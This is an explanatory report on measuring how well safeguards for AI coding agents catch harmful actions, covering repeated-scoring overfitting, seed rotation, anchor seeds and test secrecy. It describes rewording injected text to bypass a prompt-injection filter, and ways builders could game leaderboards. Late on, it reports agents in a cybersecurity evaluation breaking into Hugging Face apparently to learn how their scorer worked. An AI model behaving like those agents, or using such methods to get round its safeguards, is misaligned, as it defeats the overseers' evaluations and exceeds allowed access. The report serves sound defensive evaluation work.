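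This holds even if the builder is trying to cheat, but it requires a very large corpus. With 200 seeds, 100 rounds and 95% confidence, the best choice of η guarantees only that the displayed score is within about 57 points of the true score, which is useless. Getting within 10 points would take about 34,000 seeds, compared with about 415 if the builder had fixed its 100 versions in advance. Zheng proves a tighter bound, but it would still require more than 10,000 seeds.

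The Ladder does much better in practice than its guarantee suggests. When Blum and Hardt ran the majority-vote attack on 4,000 hidden answers, scores under the usual Kaggle method became badly inflated, while the Ladder's displayed score was off by only about as much as it would be for random answers fixed in advance. Their version sets its own step with a rough significance test. With this version, if a new safeguard changed the verdict on 20 of 200 seeds, at least 13 of those changes would have to be gains before the builder saw a new score.

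### Weaknesses later found in the Ladder

Zheng found a way to exploit the self-adjusting step. The attacker starts with answers that are half "allow" and half "block", then swaps one "allow" with one "block" in each submission. The two submissions being compared differ in only two answers, so the required gain shrinks to less than two correct answers. A swap that corrects both answers produces a new score, and the attacker can keep the swap and try another. A fixed minimum step prevents this.

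The Ladder also depends on each builder having only one account. Zheng shows that the number of accounts affects the error bound much more than the number of submissions does. A builder who used a new account for every version would see every score, rounded to the nearest step, so the Ladder would give little protection. A company that enters the same safeguard under several product names, or has several teams that compare scores, should therefore count as one builder.

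The most serious weakness appears with small samples. In *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) attacked a version of the Ladder that uses a significance test, with models that predict a number from a set of features. The attacker submits a model for each feature, keeps the feature that caused the last jump in the displayed score, tries adding each of the others to it, and repeats.

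The simulation used 120 samples, about 40 of which were used to calculate the displayed scores, and 1,000 features unrelated to the outcome. After ten rounds of this search, the displayed error was about 0.4, although the true error should have been close to 1. The search took thousands of submissions, far more than a safeguard team would normally make. The result doesn't contradict Blum and Hardt's proof, which guarantees almost nothing for so few samples.

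Chaibub Neto and colleagues reduced the problem by adding random variation to the displayed scores. They note that an attacker could still submit the same model many times and average the results, so the tester also has to limit submissions or reject duplicates. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, proves that adding noise can improve the Ladder's guarantee. Ignoring slowly growing terms, halving the guaranteed error takes about eight times as many seeds with the original Ladder and less than six times as many with the noisy version.

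Another drawback of the Ladder for safeguards is that it keeps showing the best score so far. If an update lowers the catch rate from 90% to 70%, the builder still sees 90% and might release the update, thinking the score belongs to it. This is fine in a competition, where an entrant can go back to the best submission. A builder using the Ladder should release only the version that earned the displayed score, or ask for a separate check of the new one.

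### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues' method, Thresholdout, gives an estimate for every version. The builder has a development set of seeds that it can study freely, and the tester keeps a holdout of the same kind. The tester also sets a threshold and a budget, then does the following for each version:

1. Compare its catch rates on the development set and the holdout.
2. If the difference is below the threshold, with some random noise added to the threshold, tell the builder only its development score.
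3. If the difference is above it, tell the builder the holdout score with some noise added, and subtract one from the budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

Suppose the threshold is 4 points, and a version catches 95% of the development seeds and 93% of the holdout. The tester answers "95%", which the builder already knew. If the version catches only 80% of the holdout, the tester might answer "81%" and use one unit of the budget. The builder learns something specific about the holdout only when the version is overfitted to the development set, and the budget limits how often that can happen.

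For the formal guarantee, the tester chooses a tolerance τ, a number of versions *m*, a failure probability β and a budget *B*, then sets the threshold to 3τ/4 and the noise scale to σ = τ/(96 ln(4*m*/β)). With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the version's true rate, as long as fewer than *B* versions so far have had development scores more than τ/2 from their true rates.

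The proof requires a holdout of at least 16*B*/(στ) independent seeds, or about 14 million for 100 versions, a tolerance of 10 points, 95% confidence and a budget of 10. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in the proof are not meant for direct use. Their simulation used a threshold of 4 points and 10,000 holdout records, and Thresholdout prevented the analyst from overfitting to the holdout.

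Those settings would not suit a corpus of 200 seeds. If a safeguard's true catch rate for such actions is 80%, its scores on two sets of 200 will differ by more than 4 points about a third of the time by chance, so a budget of 10 would run out after about 30 rounds even if the builder never overfitted. A threshold of 10 points would use up the budget more slowly but miss smaller problems.

### How much harm repeated scoring does in practice

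These attacks show what can happen when someone exploits the scores, but competitions have usually suffered much less. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied 120 Kaggle competitions. Entrants saw scores on one part of the test data throughout each competition, while Kaggle used a separate part only once, for the final ranking. The researchers compared the two sets of scores and found "little evidence of substantial overfitting".

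Blum and Hardt had found the same in a competition to predict the quality of photographs. Although 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions, scores on the reused data were slightly worse than on the private data, and the difference was within the range expected from chance.

Image recognition gives similar evidence. Researchers built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two heavily used collections of labelled images. Models were less accurate on the new images, but those that did better on the old images generally did better on the new ones too. If years of repeated scoring had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost much of their lead, so slightly harder images are a more likely explanation.

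*Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes one exception, a Kaggle competition with nearly 2,000 participants that used data about the Higgs boson. The team led by Lubos Motl was first on the public leaderboard but eighth in the final ranking. The team said it had "played" the public leaderboard, adjusting parameters semi-automatically to raise its score. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows large gaps between public and private scores in other competitions, but it includes some of these because their gaps were the largest, so they don't indicate how common the problem is.

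A private check can also be too small to show whether a system has overfitted to the public test. *MS MARCO* (2021) compares rankings of search systems on 5,793 public queries and 45 private ones. The system that ranked first on the public queries ranked third or fourth on average across repeated resamples of the private ones, depending on the measure. That could indicate some overfitting, but with only 45 queries it could easily be chance.

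Blum and Hardt suggest one reason why reuse often does little harm. If people use the holdout only to check whether a new version is clearly better than their previous best, they are in effect following the Ladder's rule. Competing models also tend to make the same mistakes, so hundreds of submissions may produce far fewer lucky scores than hundreds of independent models would.

These results are only partly reassuring for a safeguard team, because the competitions used larger test sets. The photograph competition computed its public scores on 3,600 items. For yes-or-no results on that many items, the margin for 1,785 versions fixed in advance would be about 4 points, compared with 14.4 points for 100 versions on 200 seeds. Kaggle entrants also know that a hidden score will decide the prize, so they have a financial reason not to overfit to the public one, while a builder who advertises the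 score it has been tuning against has an incentive to overfit.

The ARC Prize puzzle competition is closer in size to the safeguard case. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) reports that by 2024 the competition's organisers had given out about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks and acknowledged the risk of overfitting. Even for 10,000 systems fixed in advance, the margin on 100 tasks would be about 25 points. This measures the risk but is not evidence that the scores were inflated.

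### What to tell the builder after each round

One way to compare kinds of feedback is to count how much information each can reveal. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. Dwork and colleagues show that *b* bits of feedback can multiply the chance of a misleading result by at most 2<sup>*b*</sup>. For a corpus of 200 seeds, the limits per round are:

| Feedback | Possible answers | Maximum bits |
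|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 |
| Total to the nearest 5 points | 21 | 4.4 |
| Exact total | 201 | 7.7 |
| Exact totals for ten categories of 20 seeds | 21<sup>10</sup> | 44 |
| Result for every seed | 2<sup>200</sup> | 200 |

Builders usually have a rough idea of their score already, so most rounds reveal less than the maximum. Even so, ten category totals can reveal almost six times as much as one overall total.

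For routine rounds, the best default is to report only pass or fail. Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, prove that if a builder tries at most *s* versions and stops after *k* passes, the chance of any false pass is at most *s*<sup>*k*</sup>*p*, where *p* is the chance that a single bad version, fixed in advance, would pass. If the pass mark is 180 of 200 seeds, and "bad" means a true catch rate of 80% or less, a bad version passes by luck at most about once in 9,400 tests. A builder who makes up to 100 attempts and stops at the first pass therefore has at most about a 1% chance of a false pass.

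The stopping rule is essential because if the builder continues until a second pass, the bound rises above 100% and guarantees nothing, although the real risk may still be low. The test is also much better at excluding bad safeguards than slightly weak ones. A version with a true catch rate of 85% passes about 2.5% of the time, so 100 attempts could easily produce a pass. The tester should fix the pass mark in advance. The test also needs a limit on false positives, because without one a safeguard that blocks everything will pass.

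If a builder also wants to know how close it is to passing, the tester can give a total rounded to the nearest 5 points, following the Ladder's rule, and limit the number of rounds. A published catch rate should come from separate seeds that the tester uses once, after the builder has chosen its final version. Nakkiran and Błasiok likewise recommend a second holdout for anyone who wants an exact figure after a pass.

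It is better to look for weak categories in a development set than in category totals from the test corpus, because the builder can see every development seed and add more wherever the results are unclear. Category totals can help the builder decide what to fix, for example if the safeguard does badly on deleted backups, but they also reveal a lot about the corpus. With 20 seeds in a category, the 95% margin is about 30 points even for a single version, so the builder could spend weeks fixing an apparent weakness that was only bad luck.

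Missed seeds are the most useful feedback for fixing a safeguard, but revealing them also does the most to make later scores unreliable. A team can't fix much if it learns only that the safeguard failed, so the tester should freely share missed seeds from the development set. Any seeds that the tester reveals from the scored corpus become known seeds.

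## Rotating the seeds

Once a builder has learned from a seed, it no longer measures the safeguard fairly, so testers need a steady supply of new seeds. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends keeping a private test set and regularly adding new examples. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of how researchers test AI models, suggests setting the refresh interval by how fast the subject changes. A safeguard team also has to decide which seeds to replace, how many to replace at a time and what to do with the old ones. A proposed scheme with four pools of seeds and a monthly schedule would settle these questions. Builders already use parts of it.

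### Four pools

| Pool | Purpose | Source of its seeds | When a seed leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Lets the builder study and fix misses | The builder's own work; missed seeds retired from scoring | When the safeguard catches it reliably |
| Regression | Shows whether an update broke something | Past incidents; fixed development seeds; caught seeds retired from scoring | When the action is no longer possible |
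| Scored | Gives the catch rate | The reserve | After four rounds, or earlier if someone reveals it |
| Reserve | Supplies new seeds | The tester's own work | When the tester draws it at random |

Uber's practice comes close to this. Pal and colleagues study one pool of examples to find improvements and use separate held-out pools to decide whether to accept them. One held-out pool is a "golden" set of clear-cut cases, which serves the same purpose as regression seeds. The others contain attacks and samples of live traffic. Pal and colleagues give no schedule for replacing any of these pools.

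A seed based on a real incident belongs in the regression pool, not the scored pool, because the builder already knows about the incident. The PocketOS deletion was also in the news, so a newer model may have read about it in training. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI* advises the team that owned an incident to write a test for it and keep that test in the suite. Regression seeds can stay for years, but the tester should remove a seed when the tool it involves no longer exists. Otherwise the builder has to keep rules for obsolete commands, much as Trend Micro complained of having to keep old signatures for VB100.

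Before taking a seed out of the reserve, the tester should run its command on an isolated copy of the database, without the safeguard, to confirm the damage. Testing it on the safeguard would use up the seed. Two people should also independently judge the action harmful. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends this standard of independent agreement for test tasks in general.

The same guide says that tests with high pass rates can "graduate" to a regression suite. This works for tests that give developers something to improve, but it would distort a catch rate. Suppose a safeguard catches 120 of 200 scored seeds, or 60%. The tester retires 50 of the caught seeds and adds 50 new ones of the same difficulty. The safeguard now catches 70 of the remaining 150 and 30 of the new ones, so its score falls to 50% although it hasn't changed. Retiring 50 missed seeds instead would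 raise the score to 75%. The tester should therefore choose which seeds to retire by age, and consider whether the safeguard caught them only when deciding where they go next.

*BraveGuard* (2026), a safeguard for agents that operate computers, tests each version on a validation set and uses the errors to design training tasks for the next version. It reserves outside benchmarks for the final evaluation and doesn't use them to choose versions or find hard cases. This keeps the benchmark scores from influencing training, but the developers could still become familiar with a fixed benchmark if they reported results on it after every round.

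### Replacing a quarter each month

Suppose the scored pool holds 200 seeds, all new in the first month, and the tester replaces 50 of the oldest each month after that. The last of the original seeds leave after four monthly rounds, and every later seed also stays in the pool for four. The tester needs 750 seeds in the first year and 600 in each later year.

Even at this pace, most of each round is old. If the builder learns every seed after its first use, 150 of the 200 are known from the second month on. With the catch rates from the earlier example, 98% on known seeds and 60% on new ones, the results would be:

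| Month | New seeds | Known seeds | Reported catch rate | First-use catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 50 | 150 | 88.5% | 60% |
| 3 | 50 | 150 | 88.5% | 60% |

The reported rate rises by 28.5 points in the second month, although the safeguard is no better at stopping new deletions. A builder who had spent the month fixing misses could easily mistake the rise for success. The tester therefore has to report the first-use rate separately.

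Faster replacement lowers the inflation but takes more work:

| Replaced each month | New seeds a month | Rounds each seed serves | Share known | Reported catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 50 | 4 | 75% | 88.5% |
| Half | 100 | 2 | 50% | 79% |
| All | 200 | 1 | 0% | 60% |

These figures assume that the builder learns every seed and fixes nearly every miss before the next round. Some builders could work that fast. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that updates the guardrail of the Chinese security company Sangfor. The system starts with at least 30 examples of a new threat, generates about 4,000 training examples from them and retrains the guardrail. This takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. The system also monitors live traffic for unfamiliar clusters of messages, so it could detect a large batch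 of similar seeds even if the tester revealed nothing. But a builder who is told only whether the safeguard passed may learn very little, and the reported rate may then be close to the first-use rate.

The tester can check whether the builder has learned from earlier rounds by comparing catch rates on the 150 returning seeds and the 50 new ones in the same round. If the tester drew all the seeds at random from the same reserve, the two groups should be about equally hard, so a higher catch rate on the returning seeds suggests that the builder has learned from them. With so few new seeds, a gap of less than about 15 percentage points could easily be chance.

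The first-use rate is also imprecise. For a true rate of 60%, the 95% margin of error on 50 seeds is about 14 points. Saving three months' new seeds for one round of 150 would reduce the margin to about 8 points with no extra writing, but the tester would find problems later. Averaging three monthly results gives the same precision, but if the builder updated the safeguard between rounds, the average mixes results from different versions.

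Published first-use tests of agent safeguards seem to be occasional. Apollo Research retested auto mode on its holdout, and Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode on 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. Anthropic's account gives no schedule for repeating either test with new material.

Anthropic plans to expand its own set of 52 real overeager actions rather than replace it. It had already used the set to tune the first stage of auto mode and to compare designs, so those actions are no longer first-use, and any new ones would need a separate rate.

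### Families and surface variants

A new batch of seeds is useful only if it contains new problems. In one database seed, the agent mistakes the production database for a test copy and drops the table `customers_prod`. If the tester renamed the table `clients_live` and reworded the user's request, a safeguard that had learned to block this mistake would catch both versions for the same reason, even though a program that compares text would classify the second as new.

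Variants like this are easy to produce in bulk. Pal and colleagues generated many of the attacks in their benchmark by filling in templates from lists, such as nine addresses for stolen data and eight opening phrases for users. Those two lists alone could turn one template into 72 messages about the same theft.

To get real replacements, the tester can sort seeds into families by harm, tool and route. The harm is what someone loses, the tool is what the agent uses, and the route is how the session leads to the action. A new family differs in at least one of these, and preferably two:

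| | Original seed | False replacement | True replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Loss of customer records | Loss of customer records | Loss of customer records |
| Tool | Database shell | Database shell | Infrastructure tool |
| Route | Agent mistakes production for a test copy | Agent mistakes production for a test copy | Deletion is a side effect of a requested change |
| Action | Drops `customers_prod` | Drops `clients_live` | Applies a file that renames the database |

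In the true replacement, the user asks the agent to rename the production database. The agent edits a configuration file and runs a tool that applies it. This tool can't rename a database, so it deletes the old one and creates an empty one with the new name. The command doesn't mention deletion, so the safeguard has to predict what the tool will do. Anthropic wants auto mode to judge actions by their real-world impact, not their text. For example, if the agent writes commands to a file and runs the file, auto mode is supposed to judge the commands inside.

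Each new family also needs its own harmless controls, such as a configuration change that only renames a label. Ming and colleagues do something similar in training. When they add a new category of harm, they write all the harmless examples on the same topic, so the guardrail can't succeed by recognising the topic alone.

Once the builder knows one member of a family, the tester should treat the whole family as known and remove it from the scored pool. Uber already follows a version of this rule by keeping near-duplicates and variants from the same attack campaign in one pool. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which presents a guardrail for agents, uses test items written with templates and risk scenarios that were not used in training. This is a stronger test than rewording old items, though a new scenario may still involve a familiar harm and tool.

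Splitting individual seeds at random gives less protection. Pal and colleagues did this to check whether rewriting their allowlist had overfitted it to the benchmark. The safeguard wrongly approved 4.8% of the messages it should have blocked in a half of the benchmark they had not used for the rewriting, compared with 4.7% in the messages they had studied. This is good evidence that they had not merely fitted the allowlist to particular messages. But it is weaker evidence about new kinds of request, because only 1,725 of the 2,076 messages in the main part of the benchmark are unique, and they don't say whether they kept copies and messages from the same template in the same half.

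Rewording can still reveal a serious weakness. Ma and colleagues kept the attacker's goals the same and had a language model rewrite the injected text up to six times, using feedback on which versions worked. When PIGuard, a filter for injections, protected an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, the original text never succeeded, but the rewritten text succeeded 28.0% of the time. PIGuard had apparently relied heavily on how the original attacks were worded. However, the 28.0% is the success rate of an attacker who keeps trying, so it doesn't show how often PIGuard would miss attacks from a random set of new seeds. Rewording is a good check for reliance on wording, but a safeguard that passes it can still miss a new family of attacks.

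Testing only new families has a drawback too. If a safeguard misses them, the builder may have overfitted to the old seeds or may never have covered that kind of action. The tester can separate these explanations by including some new seeds from old families:

| Seeds | Catch rate in one possible result |
|---|---|
| Known seeds | 98% |
| New seeds from known families | 94% |
| Seeds from new families | 60% |

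Here the safeguard has learned the old families well but doesn't generalise to others. If it caught only 65% of the new seeds from known families, it would probably have memorised the individual seeds. In either case, the tester should report the 60% catch rate on new families separately, since customers will also encounter new kinds of deletion.

### How many families a round needs

Seeds from the same family tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated seeds. If each family has *m* seeds and the correlation between their results is ρ, then *n* seeds are worth about as much as this many independent ones:

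$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If results within a family have a correlation of 0.5, 50 seeds in ten families of five give about as much information as 17 independent seeds, and the margin of error on a 60% catch rate grows from 14 points to about 24. With 25 families of two, the margin is about 17 points. The tester should therefore write many small families.

Anthropic reports that none of 720 attacks in the Trajectory Labs test succeeded against its three newest models in auto mode, but these were ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios. If the 720 attacks were independent, zero successes would put the true success rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. If repeated attempts at one scenario nearly always end the same way, the limit is closer to 4%.

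Test writers will probably run out of new harms before they run out of new tools and routes. Anthropic groups auto mode's default rules into four kinds of harm: destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting things without good reason, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar safeguard in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where a separate agent approves or denies risky actions. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation lists much the same harms, including leaked secrets, searches for credentials, weakened security and irreversible destruction.

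A tester can use these lists to check that every round covers each kind of harm. Four harms, six tools and five routes give at most 120 combinations, some of which will make no sense. If the tester uses 25 new families a month, the combinations will run out in less than five months. At ten a month, they would last up to a year, but the results would have the wider margin of error. The tester will have to add tools and routes as agents gain new abilities, or accept less precise monthly results.

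### Comparing one round with the next

If the first-use catch rate falls from 70% in March to 58% in April, the safeguard may have become worse or the April seeds may be harder. With 50 seeds in each round, a fall of this size could also be chance. A tester can make the rounds more comparable by writing several months' seeds together and drawing each month's families at random. But the reserve ages, so later rounds may not cover new tools. Writing enough seeds for about three months at a time seems a reasonable compromise.

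Running the March version of the safeguard on the April seeds also helps explain the fall. If the March version also catches about 58%, the April seeds are probably harder and the update did no harm. If it catches 70%, the update is a likely cause of the fall. Both results are first-use rates, because neither version has been run on these seeds before. The builder has to keep the old version working, which may be impossible if it depends on a model that the provider has withdrawn.

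Small changes in the mix of seeds can also move the score. In Ma and colleagues' results for PIGuard, rewritten attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user had spelled out the whole task, but 54.2% when the user let the agent take its instructions from something it read. If a tester raised the share of these open-ended requests from 20% to 40%, replacing fully specified ones, attack success would rise by about 7 points without any change in the filter. Testers should keep the proportions the same from round to round or report each group separately.

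A single outside test can therefore be hard to compare with a builder's own figures. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of someone else's study, reports that auto mode missed 81% of harmful actions in 128 new scenarios, compared with 17% in Anthropic's own test. Overfitting might explain some of the difference, but the new scenarios all came from four kinds of task and deliberately varied how clearly the user had authorised the action. Only 160 of the 253 actions reached the model that judges commands, since auto mode allows some actions without consulting it. The summary gives no way to compare the difficulty of the two sets.

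The tester should say in the published results when the rules or the mix have changed. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* proposes software-style version numbers, with a new major version when the definition of the test changes and a new minor version when the tester adds items. Readers would then know not to compare catch rates directly across major versions.

### Anchor seeds

An anchor seed is a secret seed that the tester reuses in order to compare rounds. *GardenBench* (2026) applies a similar idea to the general abilities of language models. Its developers ran an unpublished set of questions on most of their models every day from 17 to 31 August 2026 to see whether performance changed. In a safeguard test, anchors help to explain a change in the first-use rate:

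| Catch rate on anchors | First-use catch rate | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Falls | The new seeds are harder |
| Falls | Falls | The safeguard has become worse |
| Rises | Steady | The builder has learned the anchors |
| Rises | Rises | The safeguard has improved |

These explanations hold only while the anchors stay secret. If the builder has learned some of them, a safeguard that has gotten worse could still catch anchors at the same rate, and the tester would wrongly blame harder seeds. Each use of the anchors adds to this risk, so the tester should strictly limit their use and leave their results out of the published catch rate.

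Computerised exams have had the same problem for decades. An adaptive exam picks each question based on the examinee's earlier answers, and the most informative questions tend to come up often. *Bayesian model-averaging stochastic item selection for adaptive testing* (2025) warns that examinees can memorise and share these questions. Examiners call the remedy *item exposure control*. According to *Computerized adaptive testing* (2010), some methods choose at random among several suitable questions, while others give each question a parameter that limits its use.

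The Sympson-Hetter method, which *BanditCAT and AutoIRT* (2024) cites from a 1985 conference paper, uses such a parameter. After the exam software selects a question, it shows the question only with some probability. *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2024) notes that this may not increase the use of neglected questions. The survey also recommends controlling exposure when testing AI models, because models, like students, can benefit from having seen the questions before.

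A simpler method from *Modern Sequential Analysis and its Applications to Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2011) would suit anchor seeds. Suppose each round needs *N* anchors, a share *q* of them from one category, and no anchor should appear in more than a proportion π of rounds on average. The tester keeps at least *Nq*/π anchors in that category and draws *Nq* of them at random each round. With 20 anchors a round and a limit of 25%, the whole pool must hold at least 80. If half the anchors should involve destroyed data, the tester keeps at least 40 of that kind and draws 10 each round.

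An exam's limit is designed for many different examinees, but a safeguard's builder takes part in every round. Under the 25% limit, the same builder would see each anchor about three times a year, so the tester also needs to limit each anchor's total uses. If the tester retires each anchor after four uses, the pool will need about five replacements a month once it is established.

Rationing makes the anchor rate less precise. With 20 anchors and a true catch rate of 70%, the margin of error is about 20 points, partly because each month's draw may be easier or harder than the last. *Balancing Test Accuracy and Security in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2023) describes the same trade-off in exams and proposes a setting that gives up some accuracy to reduce exposure. Exam designers can correct for differences in difficulty by trying every question on a large group first. A safeguard tester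 has only a few safeguards to try the anchors on, and every trial risks exposing them. A single month's anchors can therefore reveal only a large change, and the tester will usually have to combine several months' results.

To check for leaks, the tester can compare the safeguard's results on anchors used for the first time with its results on anchors used before, again over several months. If the safeguard does clearly better on the returning anchors, the builder has probably learned some of them. The tester should then retire the returning anchors and their families, and stop relying on comparisons made since those anchors first appeared.

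## Keeping the seeds secret

New seeds can leak to the builder through ordinary work, without anyone trying to cheat.

### Logs, outside providers and staff

When a tester plants a seed, such as a command to delete the production database, the safeguard logs the session and its verdict as it would for any other command. If the builder later uses recent logs to train the next version, the training data will include the seed, perhaps with the correct answer, even if nobody on the team has read it.

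The obvious control is to remove test sessions from the logs before training. Whoever does this has to know which sessions were tests, but the safeguard would also see a label in the session text. The tester can instead keep a private list of session numbers and delete those sessions, or give the list to a data team that doesn't work on the safeguard. This fails if someone has already made new data from the logs. For example, deleting the original session would not remove training examples that a system like Sangfor's had generated from a seed.

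Seeds can also leak through calls to an outside model provider. Many safeguards run on another company's model, so every test sends the seeds to that company. A tester who asks a chatbot to check a seed for mistakes exposes it in the same way. Testers usually rely on a contract that bars the provider from keeping the data. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles, requires such an agreement from every provider it tests, under the policy in *ARC Prize Verified*. It still acknowledges that some tasks may leak over time.

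Contract terms can also change. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article in the newsletter The Batch, Anthropic required all users of its model Claude Fable 5 to let the company keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed its private tasks. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* adds that the requirement overrode existing zero-retention agreements and customers could not opt out. A tester has no easy way to check what happens to prompts during those 30 days, though keeping them is not the same as training on them.

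A tester can avoid relying on these promises by running the model on infrastructure that doesn't share data with its developer. Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) report in *AgentHarm* that they ran their private test tasks this way, using their own deployment of the models on Microsoft's Azure cloud. But some models aren't available this way. If the safeguard runs only on the builder's servers, the builder receives the seeds during the test, so the tester should count them as known in the next round.

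Staff can leak seeds too. In a small company, the engineer who tunes the safeguard may also write the seeds. An engineer who has just written a seed in which a configuration change deletes a database will probably make sure the safeguard catches that change.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends separating the red team, the people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, from those who develop its defences. The red team can be a separate group inside the company or an outside partner. The paper recommends this to avoid shared blind spots, but the separation also helps keep seeds secret. The paper also suggests that the red team could have full knowledge of the defences. Seed writers can know everything about the safeguard without compromising secrecy, as long as its developers don't know the seeds.

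Separate teams still share meetings, and people move between them. When a seed writer joins the safeguard team, the tester should retire every seed that person has seen. A company with five engineers may do better buying seeds from a supplier, although the supplier could sell the same ones to other customers. According to *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), MLCommons, a nonprofit that runs AI benchmarks, forbids such reselling in its contracts with the suppliers who write its test prompts.

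### Published tests and web search

Once a test is public, its items can end up in anyone's training data. A well-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source projects. OpenAI published it in August 2024, and many companies used it to measure how well models write code. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and explained the decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

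OpenAI used its model GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem over 15 turns. For some problems, each of the three could reproduce the original programmer's fix or exact details of the problem description. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's ID. GPT-5 could see the answers, so its questions might have revealed some of them, but OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for such leaks.

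The audit shows that some of the problems were in the models' training data, but not how many points this added to their scores. There is some evidence that it helped. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of these, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly ask for, so a good programmer who relied on the description alone could easily have failed. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software.

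OpenAI recommends putting published test files behind a password and filtering training data strictly for canary strings. A canary string is a unique piece of text that a publisher adds to test files so that developers can find them and leave them out of training. Andriushchenko and colleagues put one in AgentHarm's repository. The string works only if developers look for it, and it doesn't protect copies of the files that omit it. It would not have protected SWE-bench Verified's original fixes, which were in public code before the benchmark existed. Testers can put canary strings in the files that store their seeds, but not in the sessions, where the safeguard could read them.

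OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement after finding fewer and milder signs of contamination in it. OpenAI later reported that the best models' scores on the benchmark's 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and audited it too. Much of the rise may be real progress. Young's study is more direct evidence against relying on public sets to test safeguards.

An agent with web access can find test material that its model never saw in training. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes three levels of such contamination. Search results may reveal the benchmark's name or a question's ID, a page may reveal part of the question's context, or a page may contain both the question and the answer. In a safeguard test, these pages become part of the session that the safeguard reads, so the safeguard could identify the deletion as a test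 even if it can't search the web itself.

Searches can also reveal seeds to outsiders, because the agent may put details of the task into a query. For this reason, the ARC Prize Foundation doesn't enable web search in its tests. But a coding agent without web access may behave differently from the one customers use. A tester can give the agent saved copies of web pages instead, but the agent may need a page that nobody saved.

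Blocking search doesn't stop an agent from looking for other ways to learn about the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

### Private tests now in use

Three organisations' tests combine public and secret material:

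| Test | Available to developers | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 308 tasks | 132 tasks |
| AILuminate | 12,000 practice prompts, 10% of them published and the rest available on request | 12,000 official prompts and a reserve |
| ARC Prize | Public tasks | Semi-private tasks, which model providers receive during tests, and private tasks for a competition |

Researchers at Gray Swan AI, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere wrote AgentHarm, which measures whether agents carry out openly harmful requests, such as ordering a fake passport. They use its private tasks to test new models and to check whether contamination has affected results on the public ones.

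The check can detect only large effects. AgentHarm's 440 tasks are four versions each of 110 scenarios, so the private part covers about 33 scenarios. For a model that refuses about half the tasks, a gap of less than about 10 points between the public and private refusal rates could be chance. If the four versions of a scenario always get the same response, that threshold rises to about 21 points.

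A safeguard only has to allow or block each action, so it can get a seed right just by remembering the correct verdict. Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that memorising the public tasks would help a model little, but their reasons don't apply to safeguards. Their reasons are that an agent has to complete several steps and that the scoring is more complex than checking one answer.

AILuminate tests how chatbots respond to prompts in 12 categories of hazard. MLCommons drew its practice and official prompts at random from the same collection, so the two sets should be about equally difficult. If the prompts are independent, chance is unlikely to explain a chatbot scoring over about 1.3 points higher on the practice prompts than on the official ones.

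The practice and official prompts may not be fully independent, because suppliers could write some prompts as variants of others. If MLCommons did not keep variants together when it drew the two sets, a developer who trained on the practice prompts could have seen variants of the official ones, and the comparison could miss some overfitting. MLCommons also has a reserve of prompts that it can rotate into the official set and monitor for signs of overfitting.

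MLCommons also keeps some details of its scoring secret. A group of models judges whether each response breaks the rules, and Ghosh and colleagues don't reveal exactly which models they used or what data they trained them on. A developer who had the same models could use them to filter a chatbot's answers and get a perfect score without making the chatbot perfectly safe. A tester who uses a model to decide which commands are harmful should keep that model secret for the same reason.

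MLCommons also bans some forms of gaming. Developers may not tune a chatbot to selectively refuse questions on the test's topics. If they advertise a system with a score, it must have the same instructions, model weights and safety features as the one tested. Even an accidental violation can lead to a permanent ban. MLCommons relies partly on developers' own declarations to enforce these rules, so it may not detect every violation.

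The ARC Prize Foundation uses its semi-private tasks to test commercial models through outside providers, and gives only a few trusted parties access to the private tasks. It tells companies not to use its evaluations as a development tool, and it releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year. It also tracks the gap between scores on the public and semi-private tasks. If the gap narrows, the semi-private tasks may be leaking.

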